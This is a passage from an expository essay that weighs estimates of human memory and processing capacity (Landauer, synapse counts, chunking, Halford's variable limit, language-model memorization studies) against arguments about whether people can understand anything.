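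Brain implants could show whether the limit is only in the output. If an implant read someone's deliberate thoughts at 1,000 bits per second, Zheng and Meister would be wrong about the speed of thought, even if they were right about typing. The implants they describe are much slower. One decoded imagined handwriting at 90 characters a minute, or 1.5 bits per second, and another decoded intended speech at 62 words a minute, about half the speed of their typist. But these devices record from only a small number of neurons, so their slowness may have nothing to do with the speed of thought.

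The number of bits also depends on what a person already knows. A character of English carries only one bit to somebody who knows English well enough to guess most of what comes next. To somebody who doesn't, the same page contains many more surprises and takes much longer to copy. A slow rate is therefore compatible with fast learning, provided that most of what the learner needs is already in place. (Psychologists call a familiar pattern that memory treats as a single unit a chunk.)

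### What Landauer measured

In *How Much Do People Remember?* (1986), the psychologist Thomas Landauer estimated that a normal adult retains around $10^9$ bits of information from experience. He based some of his estimates on how fast people put information into very long-term memory and how fast they lose it, and others on how much a person would need to know to do what people do from memory.

According to Merkle, Landauer analysed his own and others' experiments in which people read text, looked at pictures or heard words, music, sentences and nonsense syllables. Minutes or days later, the experimenters tested what the participants remembered. Many of the tests were true-or-false or multiple-choice, so that even a vague memory would help. Often, people who had never seen the material took the same test, and Landauer compared the two groups' results to correct for good guessing.

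An invented example shows how a test score becomes a number of bits. Each question has four possible answers, and people who haven't studied the material get a quarter of them right. Before a question, then, there are 2 bits of uncertainty about the answer. People who have studied it get 90% right and spread their mistakes evenly over the other three options. The uncertainty that remains once they have answered is

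$$-0.9\log_2 0.9 \;-\; 3 \times \tfrac{0.1}{3}\log_2 \tfrac{0.1}{3} \;\approx\; 0.63 \text{ bits,}$$

so they remember about 1.37 bits per question. If they studied a hundred such facts in 70 seconds, they were memorising at about 2 bits per second.

Landauer also found a rate of very nearly 2 bits per second in the real experiments. Merkle was struck that it was about the same for words, pictures and music. At that rate, 80 years of 16-hour days would give about $3.4 \times 10^9$ bits. Landauer's total is lower, presumably because he also allowed for forgetting.

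Merkle thought the total was probably accurate only to within a factor of ten. Landauer also didn't measure everything a person learns, such as how to ride a bicycle. And a test can underestimate what someone remembers. Someone who can reliably pick one photograph out of four has shown that they remember at least 2 bits about it, but they might have been able to pick it out of a thousand, which would take about 10. The real total could therefore be higher, but it would have to be thousands of times higher to change the comparison with the brain's hardware.

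### What the synapses could hold

The other way to estimate memory is to count the places where a brain could keep it. Most neuroscientists think that learning changes the strength of synapses, the connections through which one neuron affects another. In 2015, Thomas Bartol and colleagues estimated how precisely the brain sets that strength. They measured synapses in a small piece of rat hippocampus, a part of the brain important for memory, and looked for pairs in which the same neuron connected twice to the same branch of another. The two synapses in such a pair have had the same history, so any difference in their size indicates how imprecisely the brain sets their strength. The differences were small, and the team concluded that synapses come in about 26 distinguishable sizes. A synapse could therefore hold about 4.7 bits ($\log_2 26$), as much as one letter picked at random from the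 alphabet.

The number of synapses is much less certain. In 1988 Merkle cited estimates from $10^{13}$ to $10^{15}$. *A neuroscientific hypothesis on the physical nature of consciousness*, published in 2026, still gives a range from $10^{14}$ to $10^{15}$. With $10^{14}$ synapses at 4.7 bits each, the total is $4.7 \times 10^{14}$ bits, or about 59 terabytes. Zheng and Meister round the bits per synapse up to 5 and the total down to 50 terabytes. With $10^{15}$ synapses at 4.7 bits each, the total would be nearly 600 terabytes.

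All of these estimates are upper limits. They assume that each synapse can take any of its possible sizes independently of the others, and that every combination would produce a working brain. Zheng and Meister consider even 50 terabytes a vast overestimate.

Long-term memories may also be stored somewhere other than the synapses. Cook repeats several reasons for doubt that the psychologist Samuel Gershman collected. Most of the tiny spines on which synapses form in the hippocampus are replaced every two weeks, yet memories can last much longer. Fruit fly larvae that have learned to avoid a smell still avoid it as adults, although the relevant synapses break down during metamorphosis. Cook suspects that memories are stored in the pattern of genes a cell keeps switched on, though he calls this speculation. If he is right, memory capacity can't be estimated by counting synapses, and nobody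 yet has a good figure for how much these gene patterns can store.

### A lifetime on less than half a DVD

A person who handled 10 bits per second for 80 years without sleep would fill two-thirds of a single-layer DVD. If the person were awake for 16 hours a day, the total would fall to $1.7 \times 10^{10}$ bits, or about 2.1 gigabytes, under half a disc. Even this is an upper limit, because it assumes the person works like a typist at full speed all day and forgets nothing.

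| Quantity | Bits | Bytes | Single-layer DVDs |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a person remembers (Landauer) | $10^9$ | 125 megabytes | 0.03 |
| 80 years of 16-hour days at 10 bits per second | $1.7 \times 10^{10}$ | 2.1 gigabytes | 0.45 |
| Sizes of $10^{14}$ synapses at 4.7 bits each | $4.7 \times 10^{14}$ | 59 terabytes | 12,500 |

The largest figure is 470,000 times the smallest, but the three figures measure different things and could all be correct. Landauer estimated how much people can show that they remember. The middle figure is an upper limit on how much could have passed through their deliberate perception and action. The synapse figure is the number of bits needed to list the size of every synapse, whether or not those sizes record anything. Similarly, a photograph of a light switch may take several megabytes to store, although the switch holds only one bit.

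The brain may need the extra room, since memories packed as densely as possible could be hard to find. Landauer speculated that people retrieve facts so flexibly and creatively because the brain has so much more capacity than its memories require. Zheng and Meister make the related point that so much spare capacity lets the brain use inefficient storage methods. For instance, it might record one fact across thousands of synapses, each of which also helps to record many other facts.

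Some of the information in a brain comes from its genes. The human genome has about $3 \times 10^9$ letters, each carrying 2 bits, so it could contribute at most $6 \times 10^9$ bits, or about 0.75 gigabytes. Zheng and Meister estimate that a century of learning without sleep would add just under 4 gigabytes, and that the total would fit on a key-ring memory stick.

This affects the argument from Legg's theorem, which requires the shortest description of everything in a brain that affects its predictions. A list of all the synapse sizes could take up 59 terabytes. But if genes and a lifetime's experience determine most of those sizes, a few gigabytes might be enough to describe the same brain, just as a short program can describe a million digits of pi. Accidents during growth would lengthen the description, perhaps greatly, without adding knowledge.

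The sum would be too low if experience also shaped the brain without deliberate perception. Zheng and Meister consider experiments in which kittens grew up seeing only vertical stripes, which changed the wiring of their visual cortex. Because the kittens could tilt their heads, they saw lines within about 20 degrees of vertical on either side, a range of 40 degrees out of 180. Learning that lines fall within this range takes only $\log_2(180/40)$, or about 2 bits, even if it affects thousands of cells. A large change in the brain can therefore come from very little information, though some kinds of unconscious learning, such as learning to balance on a bicycle, might take much more.

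### A claim that the brain cannot be a digital computer

Figures like these are easy to misuse, because a calculation can be correct at every step and still compare quantities that aren't comparable. In *Why the Brain Cannot Be a Digital Computer*, Knight (2025) claims to prove that a lifetime of consciousness requires more information than a brain can store.

Knight estimates how many bits it would take to specify everything a person senses at one instant, which he calls a frame. He allows 25,000 bits for vision, based on compressed video, 320 for hearing, and 40 each for smell and taste. For touch, he divides the skin into 15,000 patches at 10 bits each, which makes 150,000. He puts the total for one frame at 200,000 bits. A person can distinguish about 15 frames a second, so a hundred years contains about 47 billion of them, and specifying them all would take $9.46 \times 10^{15}$ bits.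 For the brain's capacity, he multiplies 86 billion neurons by 7,000 synapses each and 4.7 bits per synapse, and gets $2.8 \times 10^{15}$ bits. By his estimates, then, specifying everything a person senses in a hundred years would take 3.4 times the brain's capacity.

Knight describes his estimate as deliberately conservative, but he rounds up his total for the senses from about 175,000 bits and assumes that people live to a hundred and never sleep. With the unrounded total and 80 years of 16-hour days, the requirement falls to about $4.4 \times 10^{15}$ bits. A brain with $10^{15}$ synapses, at the top of the published range, could hold $4.7 \times 10^{15}$ bits, so the shortage disappears even if the brain needs to store every frame.

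Knight thinks that specifying what a person experiences now takes as many bits as all the frames since birth put together, because the present experience depends on what came before. His example is someone drinking wine on a beach at sunset. A sip of red wine leaves the drinker calm if the last sip was also red, but startles the drinker if the last sip was white. The present experience therefore depends on both frames and, by the same reasoning, on every frame since birth. Knight adds that it makes no difference whether the person remembers them.

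But something can depend on a long history without containing it. Changing a single 4 to a 5 anywhere in a billion-digit number would change the final state of the two-bit device that checks whether the number is divisible by 3. Similarly, a bank balance fits on one line but depends on every deposit and withdrawal.

Knight writes the conscious state at a given moment as a function $g$ of all the frames so far. However many frames go into $g$, the number of bits needed to store its value is the logarithm of the number of values it can take. To count the bits in every frame, Knight would have to show that every possible history leads to a different experience, so that two people whose lives differed only in the feel of one breeze forty years ago could never feel exactly the same today. The wine example shows only that some past differences affect present experience.

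If the argument did work, an analogue brain with the same synapses would run out of room just as a digital one would, because the synapses' capacity limits what they can store by any method. Knight considers three ways to avoid this problem: that the brain doesn't produce all of consciousness, that it uses some non-classical process, or that estimates of its capacity are badly wrong. A fourth is that brains forget most of what they sense. At 15 frames a second of 200,000 bits each, Knight's person would have to keep 3 million bits every second, while Landauer's experiments suggest that real people keep about 2 bits a second.

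Knight cites Landauer as support, dating the paper to 2001 and reporting its estimate as $10^{13}$ to $10^{14}$ bits. But the volume and page numbers in his reference are those of Landauer's 1986 paper, which gives about $10^9$ bits, so the figure he reports is 10,000 to 100,000 times too large. Knight writes that his own figure for the brain's capacity "aligns" with Landauer's, but even the figure he reports is at least 28 times smaller than his own. Landauer's actual estimate is nearly three million times smaller, and it is an estimate of what people remember, not what their synapses could hold. Another figure in this subject also differs between sources. Caltech's news item *Thinking Slowly* quotes Meister as saying that the senses take in a trillion bits every moment, but his paper with Zheng gives a billion per second.

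Merkle describes an older estimate with much the same error. The mathematician John von Neumann put the capacity of memory at $10^{20}$ bits by counting all the nerve impulses in a lifetime, which assumes the brain keeps a record of each one.

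## Whether understanding a thing takes as many bits as the thing itself

People can understand the tides without memorising tide tables, so understanding something doesn't always require holding all of its bits. If it did, nobody could understand a human genome or a brain, because the genome alone contains up to 6 billion bits and, by Landauer's estimate, a person remembers about 1 billion in a lifetime. People who think the brain's capacity doesn't limit understanding rely on explanations being much shorter than the things they explain, while those who think it does need at least some exceptions.

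### A law and what it leaves over

Suppose a student lets a ball fall for 1,000 different lengths of time and records how far it falls each time, to the nearest centimetre. If the longest fall is about 10 metres, each distance is one of roughly 1,000 values and takes 10 bits to write down. The whole table of distances takes 10,000 bits.

The student then learns Galileo's law, that the distance grows with the square of the time. Say the law takes 100 bits to write out, including the strength of gravity, and the measurements are never wrong by more than a centimetre. Anyone with the law and the list of times can reconstruct the table if they also know, for each fall, whether the recorded distance was a centimetre too long, a centimetre too short or exactly right. That takes $\log_2 3$, or about 1.6 bits per fall. The total is

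$$L(\text{theory}) + L(\text{data given theory}) \approx 100 + 1{,}585 = 1{,}685 \text{ bits.}$$

A cruder theory takes more bits in total. The best straight line through the same data misses by up to 1.3 metres in either direction, so each correction takes about 8 bits and the total is over 8,000. A more elaborate theory also takes more bits. A formula with 1,000 adjustable numbers can fit every measurement exactly, with no corrections, but writing out the formula takes about as many bits as the table did. The minimum description length principle in statistics is to choose the theory with the smallest total, counting both the theory and its corrections.

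Splitting the description in two also deals with the row of ten billion coin tosses repeated a hundred times, which by Chaitin's definition has a theory ten billion bits long. In a two-part description, "the row repeats a hundred times" can be the theory and the tosses can be the data. A person then has to understand only the theory, which is a few dozen bits long. Moving the tosses into the theory gives the same total length, so the principle needs a tie-break that prefers the shortest theory that reaches the minimum.

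For most purposes the student can discard the 1,585 bits of corrections. In *Limitations of the human mind*, Skalidris (2024) asked a philosophy forum why anyone would expect human minds to have the right tools for understanding the universe. A commenter called apokrisis replied that knowledge comes from discarding information, not accumulating it. Skalidris objected that an isolated pair of fundamental particles would have no noise to discard. That is fair, but it only means that the second part of the description would be empty, and it doesn't determine how long the law for the particles would be.

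### What a short description leaves out

A shorter description isn't always easier to understand. A compressed file of a physics textbook is perhaps a third of the original size, but nobody can read it. A short program can also take a very long time to run, and for some programs there may be no quicker way to find out what they do than running them.

Even a short formula that is easy to read and quick to use may explain very little. In 1885 the Swiss schoolteacher Johann Balmer found that the wavelengths of visible light given off by hydrogen fit

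$$\lambda = 364.6 \text{ nm} \times \frac{n^2}{n^2 - 4}$$

for $n = 3, 4, 5$ and so on. Putting in $n = 3$ gives 656 nanometres, which is hydrogen's red line. The formula also worked for ultraviolet lines that Balmer hadn't used to find it. He could state it and apply it to new cases, but he couldn't say why it held. Niels Bohr gave a reason in 1913, when he proposed that the electron in a hydrogen atom can have only certain energies.

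Someone who thinks that understanding is just compression could answer that Bohr compressed more than Balmer did. Bohr calculated Balmer's 364.6 from the mass and charge of the electron and Planck's constant, which physicists already needed for other laws, so physics as a whole got shorter. This is a good answer, and much of what people mean by "why" may be compression over a wider range of facts. But it doesn't help with the unreadable textbook, because a person needs a description they can use, which is often much longer than the shortest one.

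An explanation can be much longer than the thing it explains and still fit easily in a person's memory. The equations of general relativity fit on one line, while a textbook that teaches them may run to 1,000 pages. At 3,000 characters a page and one bit per character, the textbook carries about 3 million bits, or 0.3% of Landauer's estimate of what a person remembers. At the 2 bits per second he measured, memorising it would take around 420 hours. The capacity argument would apply only to an explanation hundreds of times longer than this textbook.

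### Bits and chunks

People can think about only a small part of what they know at one time, and this limits them more than how much they can remember over a lifetime. Miller (1956), in *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two*, asked whether bits were the right measure of the size of that part.

Bits worked as a measure for some tasks. According to Miller, people identifying a tone by its pitch convey about 2.5 bits per judgement, which is enough to tell about six tones apart. But bits didn't work for repeating back a list. People could repeat about nine binary digits, which carry 9 bits, or about five short words, which carry about 50 bits if they are drawn from a list of a thousand. The number of items stayed roughly the same while the number of bits varied fivefold, so Miller counted items instead and called them chunks.

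The difference matters because people can fit more information into a chunk. Most people would struggle to repeat 110101001111 after hearing it once. Someone who has learned to convert each group of three binary digits into one ordinary digit can easily remember it as 6517 and convert it back. Miller thought that this kind of recoding lets people "break (or at least stretch)" the bottleneck. He suspected that the appearance of seven in so many experiments was a coincidence.

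A later paper by the psychologist Nelson Cowan, *The Magical Mystery Four*, puts the central memory limit lower, at 3 to 5 meaningful items for young adults. Cowan distinguishes this limit from the number of items people can repeat, which varies with the task. For example, someone can repeat a phone number with well over four digits by grouping the digits and saying them over silently.

In *Acquisition of a Memory Skill*, Ericsson, Chase and Faloon (1980) report that a student in the 1970s used grouping to increase his memory span from 7 digits to 79 after more than 230 hours of laboratory practice. That is an increase from about 23 bits to about 262. The digits were random, so he can't have done it by finding a pattern in them.

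The student was a long-distance runner, and he remembered groups of digits as running times, such as 35 minutes and 26 seconds for 3526. With four digits to a group, 79 digits still make 20 groups, far more than Cowan's limit. But *A Mnemonic System for Digit Span* (Chase and Ericsson, 1979) describes a hierarchy in which groups belong to larger groups. If each group had four members, three levels would be enough for 64 digits and four levels for 256. He could store the times in long-term memory and needed to think about only one small part of the hierarchy at once.

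He was not a rare exception. In *Mnemonic training for the acquisition of skilled digit memory*, two people with average memory spans learned to reproduce strings of 80 to 90 digits by turning them into historical dates or concrete nouns and picturing these along a familiar route. Chase and Ericsson give other examples, such as expert telegraphers who could fall 15 to 20 words behind an incoming Morse message without losing any of it. In *Expert Performance*, Ericsson and Charness (1994) conclude that people can acquire skills that get round basic limits on working memory.

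These skills take a long time to acquire and apply only to particular subjects. Knowing many running times is little help in remembering a row of consonants. A more serious problem is that remembering digits differs from understanding. The runner could remember each group of digits separately, without relating the twentieth group to the third and eleventh, whereas the parts of an explanation usually depend on one another.

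### Five variables at once

Halford, Wilson and Phillips (1998), in *Processing capacity defined by relational complexity*, proposed measuring a person's processing capacity by how many things the person can relate to one another in a single step, rather than by the number of items. "Bigger than" relates two things, and addition relates three, the two numbers being added and the sum that depends on both.

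To find the limit, Halford needed a task that people couldn't easily split into smaller ones. He and three colleagues used statistical interactions, in which the effect of one variable depends on the values of others. For example, if fertiliser helps plants only when they get enough water, that is a two-way interaction. If this is true only in sandy soil, the interaction is three-way, and if it is true only of young plants in sandy soil, it is four-way.

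In *How many variables can humans process?* (2005), Halford's team asked people to interpret graphs of such interactions. People were slower and less accurate with four-way interactions than with three-way ones, and did no better than chance with five-way interactions. A summary quoted in the blog post *You can handle four variables at a time* (2005) describes the participants as academics used to interpreting such data, so inexperience doesn't explain these results. Their confidence fell along with their performance, according to the University of Queensland (2005), where Halford worked.

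A graph of a five-way interaction also contains more data. If each variable has two values, three variables have 8 combinations, four have 16 and five have 32. People might fail because there is too much to look at. A later study with a similar task, *Generating distant analogies facilitates relational integration* (2022), helps to separate the two explanations because it included pairs of three-way interactions. A pair has 16 combinations, the same as one four-way interaction, but nobody has to relate more than three variables at once. Of the 86 participants, 73% answered both questions about the pairs correctly, and 58% answered both questions about the four-way interactions correctly. So the number of variables seems to matter separately from the amount of data. However, a majority still coped with four, so it looks more like understanding gets steeply harder as variables are added than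 like it stops at a fixed limit.

In an earlier statement from the University of Queensland (1998), Halford said that people who reach his limit typically have all the knowledge and skill they need but can't bring enough of it together in one decision. Of all the measured limits on the brain, this is probably the most relevant to understanding, because it resembles the program that won't start until all of it is in memory. If an explanation requires a person to relate five or more things at the same time and can't be split up, writing it down won't help.

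### Does chunking remove the limit or move it?

People routinely use theories with far more than four variables by chunking the variables together. *Planning Following Stroke* gives the example of speed, which relates three variables because it is distance divided by time. A driver can read speed off a dial as a single number and has capacity left to relate it to other things, such as the distance to the car in front. But a driver who thinks only about the dial can't work out how the speed would change if the same journey took longer. That requires unpacking the chunk, which adds to the mental load.

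With chunking, a person can still relate only about four things at a time, but can choose what the things are and how much each contains. Whether this is enough to understand everything depends on whether every explanation can be split into steps that each relate only about four things.

In one sense every explanation does. The two-switch device couldn't light its lamp when exactly one switch was on, but three such devices could, and engineers build computers out of parts that each relate three variables, two inputs and one output. According to *Genetic Basis of a Cognitive Complexity Metric*, most five-year-olds can relate three variables. Any calculation that a computer can do is therefore a series of steps that a five-year-old could in principle take, so a limit of four variables can't by itself put any calculation out of reach.

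According to the same source, most two-year-olds can relate only two variables. A mind that stayed at this level could never combine information from two places, however many steps it took, because each step would have only one input and one output. This fits the idea that humans have crossed a threshold that some other minds have not. The AskPhilosophers reader's everlasting nine-year-old would already be past it.

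In practice, the drawback of small steps is that the more there are, the more intermediate results somebody has to keep somewhere. *Constructivist developmental theory is needed in developmental neuroscience* points out that keeping in mind things needed later takes mental effort, as does relating variables.

A good chunk keeps the number of steps down. Suppose a lamp lights when an odd number of five switches are on. Every switch matters, since flipping any one of them changes the lamp whatever the others are doing. But a person can count the switches that are on, or go along the row keeping track of "odd" or "even", instead of thinking about five variables. Now suppose somebody tossed a coin for each of the 32 combinations to decide whether the lamp lights. No chunk is likely to help with that rule, but there is nothing to understand about it beyond the list of results, as with any row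 of coin tosses.

Ciphers are a third case, and they suggest that the limit on variables could prevent understanding even where there is something to understand. A modern cipher has a short description, but its designers try to ensure that no summary of part of the input helps predict the output. People understand how a cipher works and why each stage is there because its designers built it in stages, each with a purpose. A rule of the same kind that nobody had designed might be much harder to understand. Someone could check every step and still have no idea what the whole was for, which is also a common complaint about very long proofs.

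Some researchers treat the four-variable limit as a limit on comprehension. *An alternative to the black box* describes a method for producing job-scheduling rules that people can follow, and it restricts each rule to three variables after the first question because of Halford's result. The restriction is sensible for a manager who wants to see a rule's logic at a glance. But a person can follow a much longer rule by answering one question at a time, and *Missing the Wood for the Wrong Trees* argues that most decisions about controlling a complex system are sequential too.

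### What language models memorise

Researchers can't erase a person's memory before an experiment, so it is hard to tell how much of the person's performance comes from storing the material and how much from finding patterns in it. They can, however, start with a language model that has not learned anything yet. A language model is a program that predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text, using a large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. Training adjusts the parameters to improve the predictions.

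*How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) measured how many bits a model can store by training small models on sequences of 64 random tokens. Each token was equally likely to be any of 2,048, so it carried 11 bits. A model that has memorised nothing gives the right token a probability of 1 in 2,048. If a trained model gives it a probability of 1 in 2, only 1 bit of uncertainty remains, and the model has memorised the other 10. Random tokens have no patterns to learn, so the model can only get better at predicting them by memorising them.

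The team added up these gains over larger and larger sets of sequences. The total rose, then leveled off at an amount roughly proportional to the number of parameters, about 3.6 bits each. A model with 6.9 million parameters stored about 25 million bits. The figure is a lower bound, because a model trained with a better method might have stored more. Each parameter had room for 16 bits, and doubling that to 32 raised the amount stored per parameter only from 3.5 bits to 3.8. As with synapses, counting the states the hardware can take overestimates how much the system remembers.

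The team then repeated the experiment with real text, which has patterns to find. They had to separate what a model had memorised from what it could work out. A model that gives the correct value of $2^{100}$ might have seen it in training or calculated it. They therefore compared each model with a reference model trained on far more text and counted as memory only what the reference model couldn't have predicted.

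While the training text was small enough to fit, the models mostly stored it. Once the text exceeded their capacity, they stored less about individual passages and got better at predicting text they had never seen. Morris and colleagues mention a theory that a model without enough room to store each passage separately has to share information between passages, and that this shared information is the general pattern.

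If that is right, a limited memory can help, because a model that can't store all its data is pushed towards learning the rule behind it. The models people use are trained on far more data than they can store. One example in the study has 8 billion parameters, which could store 3.6 gigabytes at 3.6 bits each, and its training text came to about 7 terabytes.

### Rules that are quicker to learn than tables

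Whether running out of room causes the change is less clear. Song and Ye (*How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, 2026) trained small models on a task with a known rule, division in a number system that wraps round at a prime number. In the system that wraps round at 7, for example, 3 divided by 5 is 2, because 5 times 2 is 10, and 10 is 3 more than 7. Each model was trained on half of the possible divisions and had to predict the answers to the rest.

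For the prime 113, half the table has 6,328 entries and takes about 43,000 bits to memorise. Song and Ye estimated that their models stored 0.785 bits per parameter, so a model would need about 55,000 parameters to memorise it. For several primes, models slightly too small to memorise half the table found a solution that worked on the unseen half. So did somewhat larger models, which learned the rule without memorising the entries first, even though they had room to.

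Song and Ye's explanation is that a model first does whichever is quicker, memorising the table or learning the rule. They timed how long models took to memorise random tables of the same size. By their formula, a table that fills a tenth of a model's capacity takes about 37 passes through the data, and one that fills half takes about 3,100. A small model is therefore very slow to memorise, and learns the rule first. A large model memorises quickly and learns the rule only later, a delay that researchers call grokking. Song and Ye predicted that for primes above about 168, no size of model would reliably memorise first. They found exceptions at 173, 181 and 191, but the prediction held at 193, 197 and 199 for every size they tried.

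A model may fail to use a regularity in its training data. Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, trained models on sets of invented facts. The facts were independent in some sets, while in others some facts followed from the rest, as "B is A's sibling" follows from "A is B's sibling". With carefully tuned training, models needed less width to learn the sets with regularities, at least when there were 360 or more facts. With less careful tuning, which they describe as typical of earlier work, this advantage disappeared. A shorter description of the facts existed in both cases, so whether a learner benefits from one depends on how it learns as well as how much it can hold.

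The figure of 3.6 bits per parameter isn't fixed either. Basareh and colleagues got just over 2 for their larger sets of facts. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) reports a lower bound of about 2 for small sets of extra parameters added to a trained model. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) takes the range to be 2 to 4, which excludes Song and Ye's lower figure. The studies used different data, amounts of training and definitions of success.

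Nguyen, Norman and Reddy (2026), in *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers*, found a capacity of only 0.5 to 1 bit per parameter, but their models also got better at memorising with practice, which resembles the runner's progress with digits. They trained models on random strings of 100 binary digits and then replaced all the strings with new ones. Accuracy fell to chance and then recovered much faster than it had risen the first time. The largest single-layer model learned some of the new strings after seeing them once. Since the strings had no pattern, the models must have learned something about how to memorise. Part of each model had learned to identify a string from the digits seen so far, and this worked even for strings it had not been trained on.

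### From models to people

The similarity between 3.6 bits per parameter and 4.7 bits per synapse is probably a coincidence. Morris and colleagues measured what a model could reproduce, while Bartol's team measured how many sizes of synapse they could tell apart. The human equivalent of the 3.6 figure would be Landauer's billion bits divided by at least $10^{14}$ synapses, or about 0.00001 bits per synapse.

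By these estimates, people come nowhere near filling their memories, so they can't be looking for rules because they lack room. Song and Ye's explanation, which is based on speed, applies better to people. At 2 bits per second, a person would need six hours to memorise the 43,000 bits of the division table, even if they forgot nothing. Someone who can already multiply could learn the rule in a few minutes. If people prefer explanations to lists, it may be partly because they memorise so slowly. This is speculation, since people and models learn in very different ways, but if it is right, low throughput encourages understanding as well as delaying it.

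The experiments also test prediction, and dividing correctly does not show that a model can explain why the method works. They do show that a system can handle cases it has never seen while storing much less than a full table of answers. This is already clear in people, who learn to multiply without memorising every product, but the experiments are useful because they measure both the amount stored and the size of the full table.

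### Subjects that may not compress

Biology may not compress as well as physics, which is unusually compressible. Cells translate genes into proteins using a code of 64 three-letter words, each standing for one of 20 amino acids or for "stop". Written out as a table, the code takes about 280 bits. It has some regularity, since the third letter often makes no difference, but nobody has derived the whole table from a shorter law, so biologists look it up. Much of the table may be an accident of history.

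A cell contains thousands of mechanisms with similar histories. Natural selection is a short theory that applies to all of them, but it leaves most of the detail in the second part of the description. That part was measurement error in the falling-ball experiment, but in biology it includes details a doctor needs, such as which protein a drug binds to and which mutation causes a disease.

This alone doesn't make biology too big to understand. If a thousand mechanisms each have a short explanation, a person can understand any one of them, and different people can specialise in different ones. Many biological systems can also be summarised well. "The heart is a pump" leaves out the behaviour of billions of cells but is accurate enough for much of medicine. Understanding would hit a limit only if the answer to some question depended on a very large number of details together, and no summary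 preserved what matters. Nobody has shown that any question about cells is like this.

A particular person's brain is a better candidate. *Thoughts on hardware compute requirements for AGI* gives a rough estimate that a brain has at most about 100 billion bits of learned information that can't be compressed further, far less than its 100 trillion synapses might suggest. Even so, 100 billion bits is a hundred times what Landauer thought a person remembers, and reading it at 10 bits per second would take 317 years. If a brain contains anything close to that amount, nobody could learn everything in another person's brain, and Hayek would be right that a mind can't explain itself in full detail.

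The same author thinks that the general design behind human intelligence is much simpler, perhaps simple enough for a small team of programmers to work out by trial and error. If so, a short theory could explain how brains learn, but recording what one brain has learned would take an enormous table. A small part of that table is enough to answer many questions about a person. For example, a woman may be afraid of dogs because one bit her when she was four. But whether she will leave her job next year might depend on thousands of memories and habits. Her friends rely on chunks such as "cautious" and are often right. If no better summary exists, a full explanation of her decision could be too long for anyone to take in, even though each item in it would be easy to understand.

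## Whether understanding can be extended by notes, computers and other people

If a full explanation of a woman's decision is too long for anyone to take in, her friends could still write it down, search it with a computer or divide it among themselves, but it is less clear that any of them would then understand the decision. Deutsch's argument that people can understand anything depends on such aids extending a person's understanding, because he counts added memory and speed as the person's own.

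### Einstein's pencil

In *The Beginning of Infinity*, Deutsch quotes Einstein's remark, "My pencil and I are more clever than I." Most people can't multiply 4,827 by 6,395 in their heads because they lose track of the partial results. On paper, each step involves only two or three digits, and the rest stays on the page. Someone who works on paper understands the multiplication as well as someone who can do it mentally. Deutsch sees a computer as the same kind of aid as a pencil, but much faster.

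One commenter on this passage thought that the pencil example supports less than Deutsch claims. Einstein used the pencil to save memory and catch mistakes, but the important points ended up back in his head, where he could reason from them. This doesn't happen when the computation is big enough. The commenter imagined building a computer that simulates a human being down to the smallest scale in physics, with proof that the simulation was accurate. The builder still wouldn't understand it in the ordinary sense, and any understanding would belong to the builder and the computer together.

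The commenter compared this to the Chinese room, a thought experiment the philosopher John Searle published in 1980. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rulebook in English. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese. He looks up the characters by their shapes, follows the rules and passes out other characters, which are good answers. Searle argued that the man does everything a computer does when it runs a program, yet he understands no Chinese. The usual reply is that the man is only part of a system, and the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answered that if the man memorised the rulebook and worked outdoors, the whole system would be inside him and he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

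A real person probably couldn't memorise the rulebook, since even a language model with 8 billion parameters can store about 29 times what Landauer estimated a person remembers. But the thought experiment only requires someone with a better memory, and it gives a reason to doubt that moving information into a person's head is enough to produce understanding.

The systems reply to Searle's Chinese room doesn't help Deutsch either. If the man and the rulebook together understand Chinese but the man alone doesn't, then no person in the room understands it. Deutsch needs a reason to count aids such as the rulebook as part of the person.

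The commenter conceded that their future self could understand anything if engineers very slowly added better hardware to their brain, until thoughts ran smoothly across the old and new parts and the commenter came to regard the additions as part of their own mind. But that future self couldn't come back and explain what it understood to the commenter of today, just as the commenter couldn't explain to their kindergarten self what group theory (the mathematics of symmetry) has to do with semiconductors.

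This concession supports most of Deutsch's position. Five-year-olds can't understand semiconductors, but nobody concludes that people can't, since five-year-olds grow up. However, the concession doesn't apply to someone who merely owns a powerful computer.

### When a notebook is part of a mind

The same question arises for the senses. People can't see ultraviolet light, but detectors turn it into something they can see. Boudry and colleagues point out that whether humans are closed to ultraviolet depends on whether the equipment counts. They add that artefacts extend what people can think, whether or not they count as part of the mind. That is enough for their argument, but Deutsch's argument requires the understanding to belong to the person.

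The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers proposed a way to decide such cases in *The Extended Mind* (1998). In their example, Inga wants to see an exhibition, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street and goes there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, looks up the address in a notebook he always carries and goes there too. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before he looked, because the notebook does for him what memory does for Inga. They give four conditions that his notebook meets, though they were unsure whether the last is necessary. The table applies these conditions to a proof checker, which is a program that looks for gaps in a mathematical proof, and to an imagined brain implant that stores information.

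| Condition | Otto's notebook | Proof checker | Brain implant |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person relies on it constantly | Yes | Only when working on proofs | Yes, if it is always on |
| The information is easy to get at | Yes | The verdict is, but the reasons may not be | Yes |
| The person accepts the information automatically | Yes | Mostly | Yes, if it feels like memory |
| The information is there because the person accepted it earlier | Yes | No | Only for things the person had already learned |

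By these criteria, a proof checker's verdict might become part of what a mathematician believes, but the steps of the proof would not if the mathematician had never looked at them.

Even a device that met all four conditions might not extend a person's understanding. Clark and Chalmers were writing about beliefs, and a person can believe something about an address without relating it to other beliefs. If Otto's notebook contained a forty-line proof, he might count as believing every line, but to see why the theorem holds he would have to relate the lines to one another. Like anyone else, he can relate only about four things at a time, so the notebook increases how much he can store but not how much he can relate in one step.

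An implant could in principle also do some of the relating, like the artificial brain part that Deutsch described to Patel. But an implant that delivered only conclusions would leave its owner in the same position as someone with a proof checker, however fast the connection. Deutsch's argument requires the owner to understand the conclusions. Nobody has built an implant that could test this, but mathematicians have been arguing since the 1970s about proofs that only a computer can check.

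### Proofs that nobody can read through

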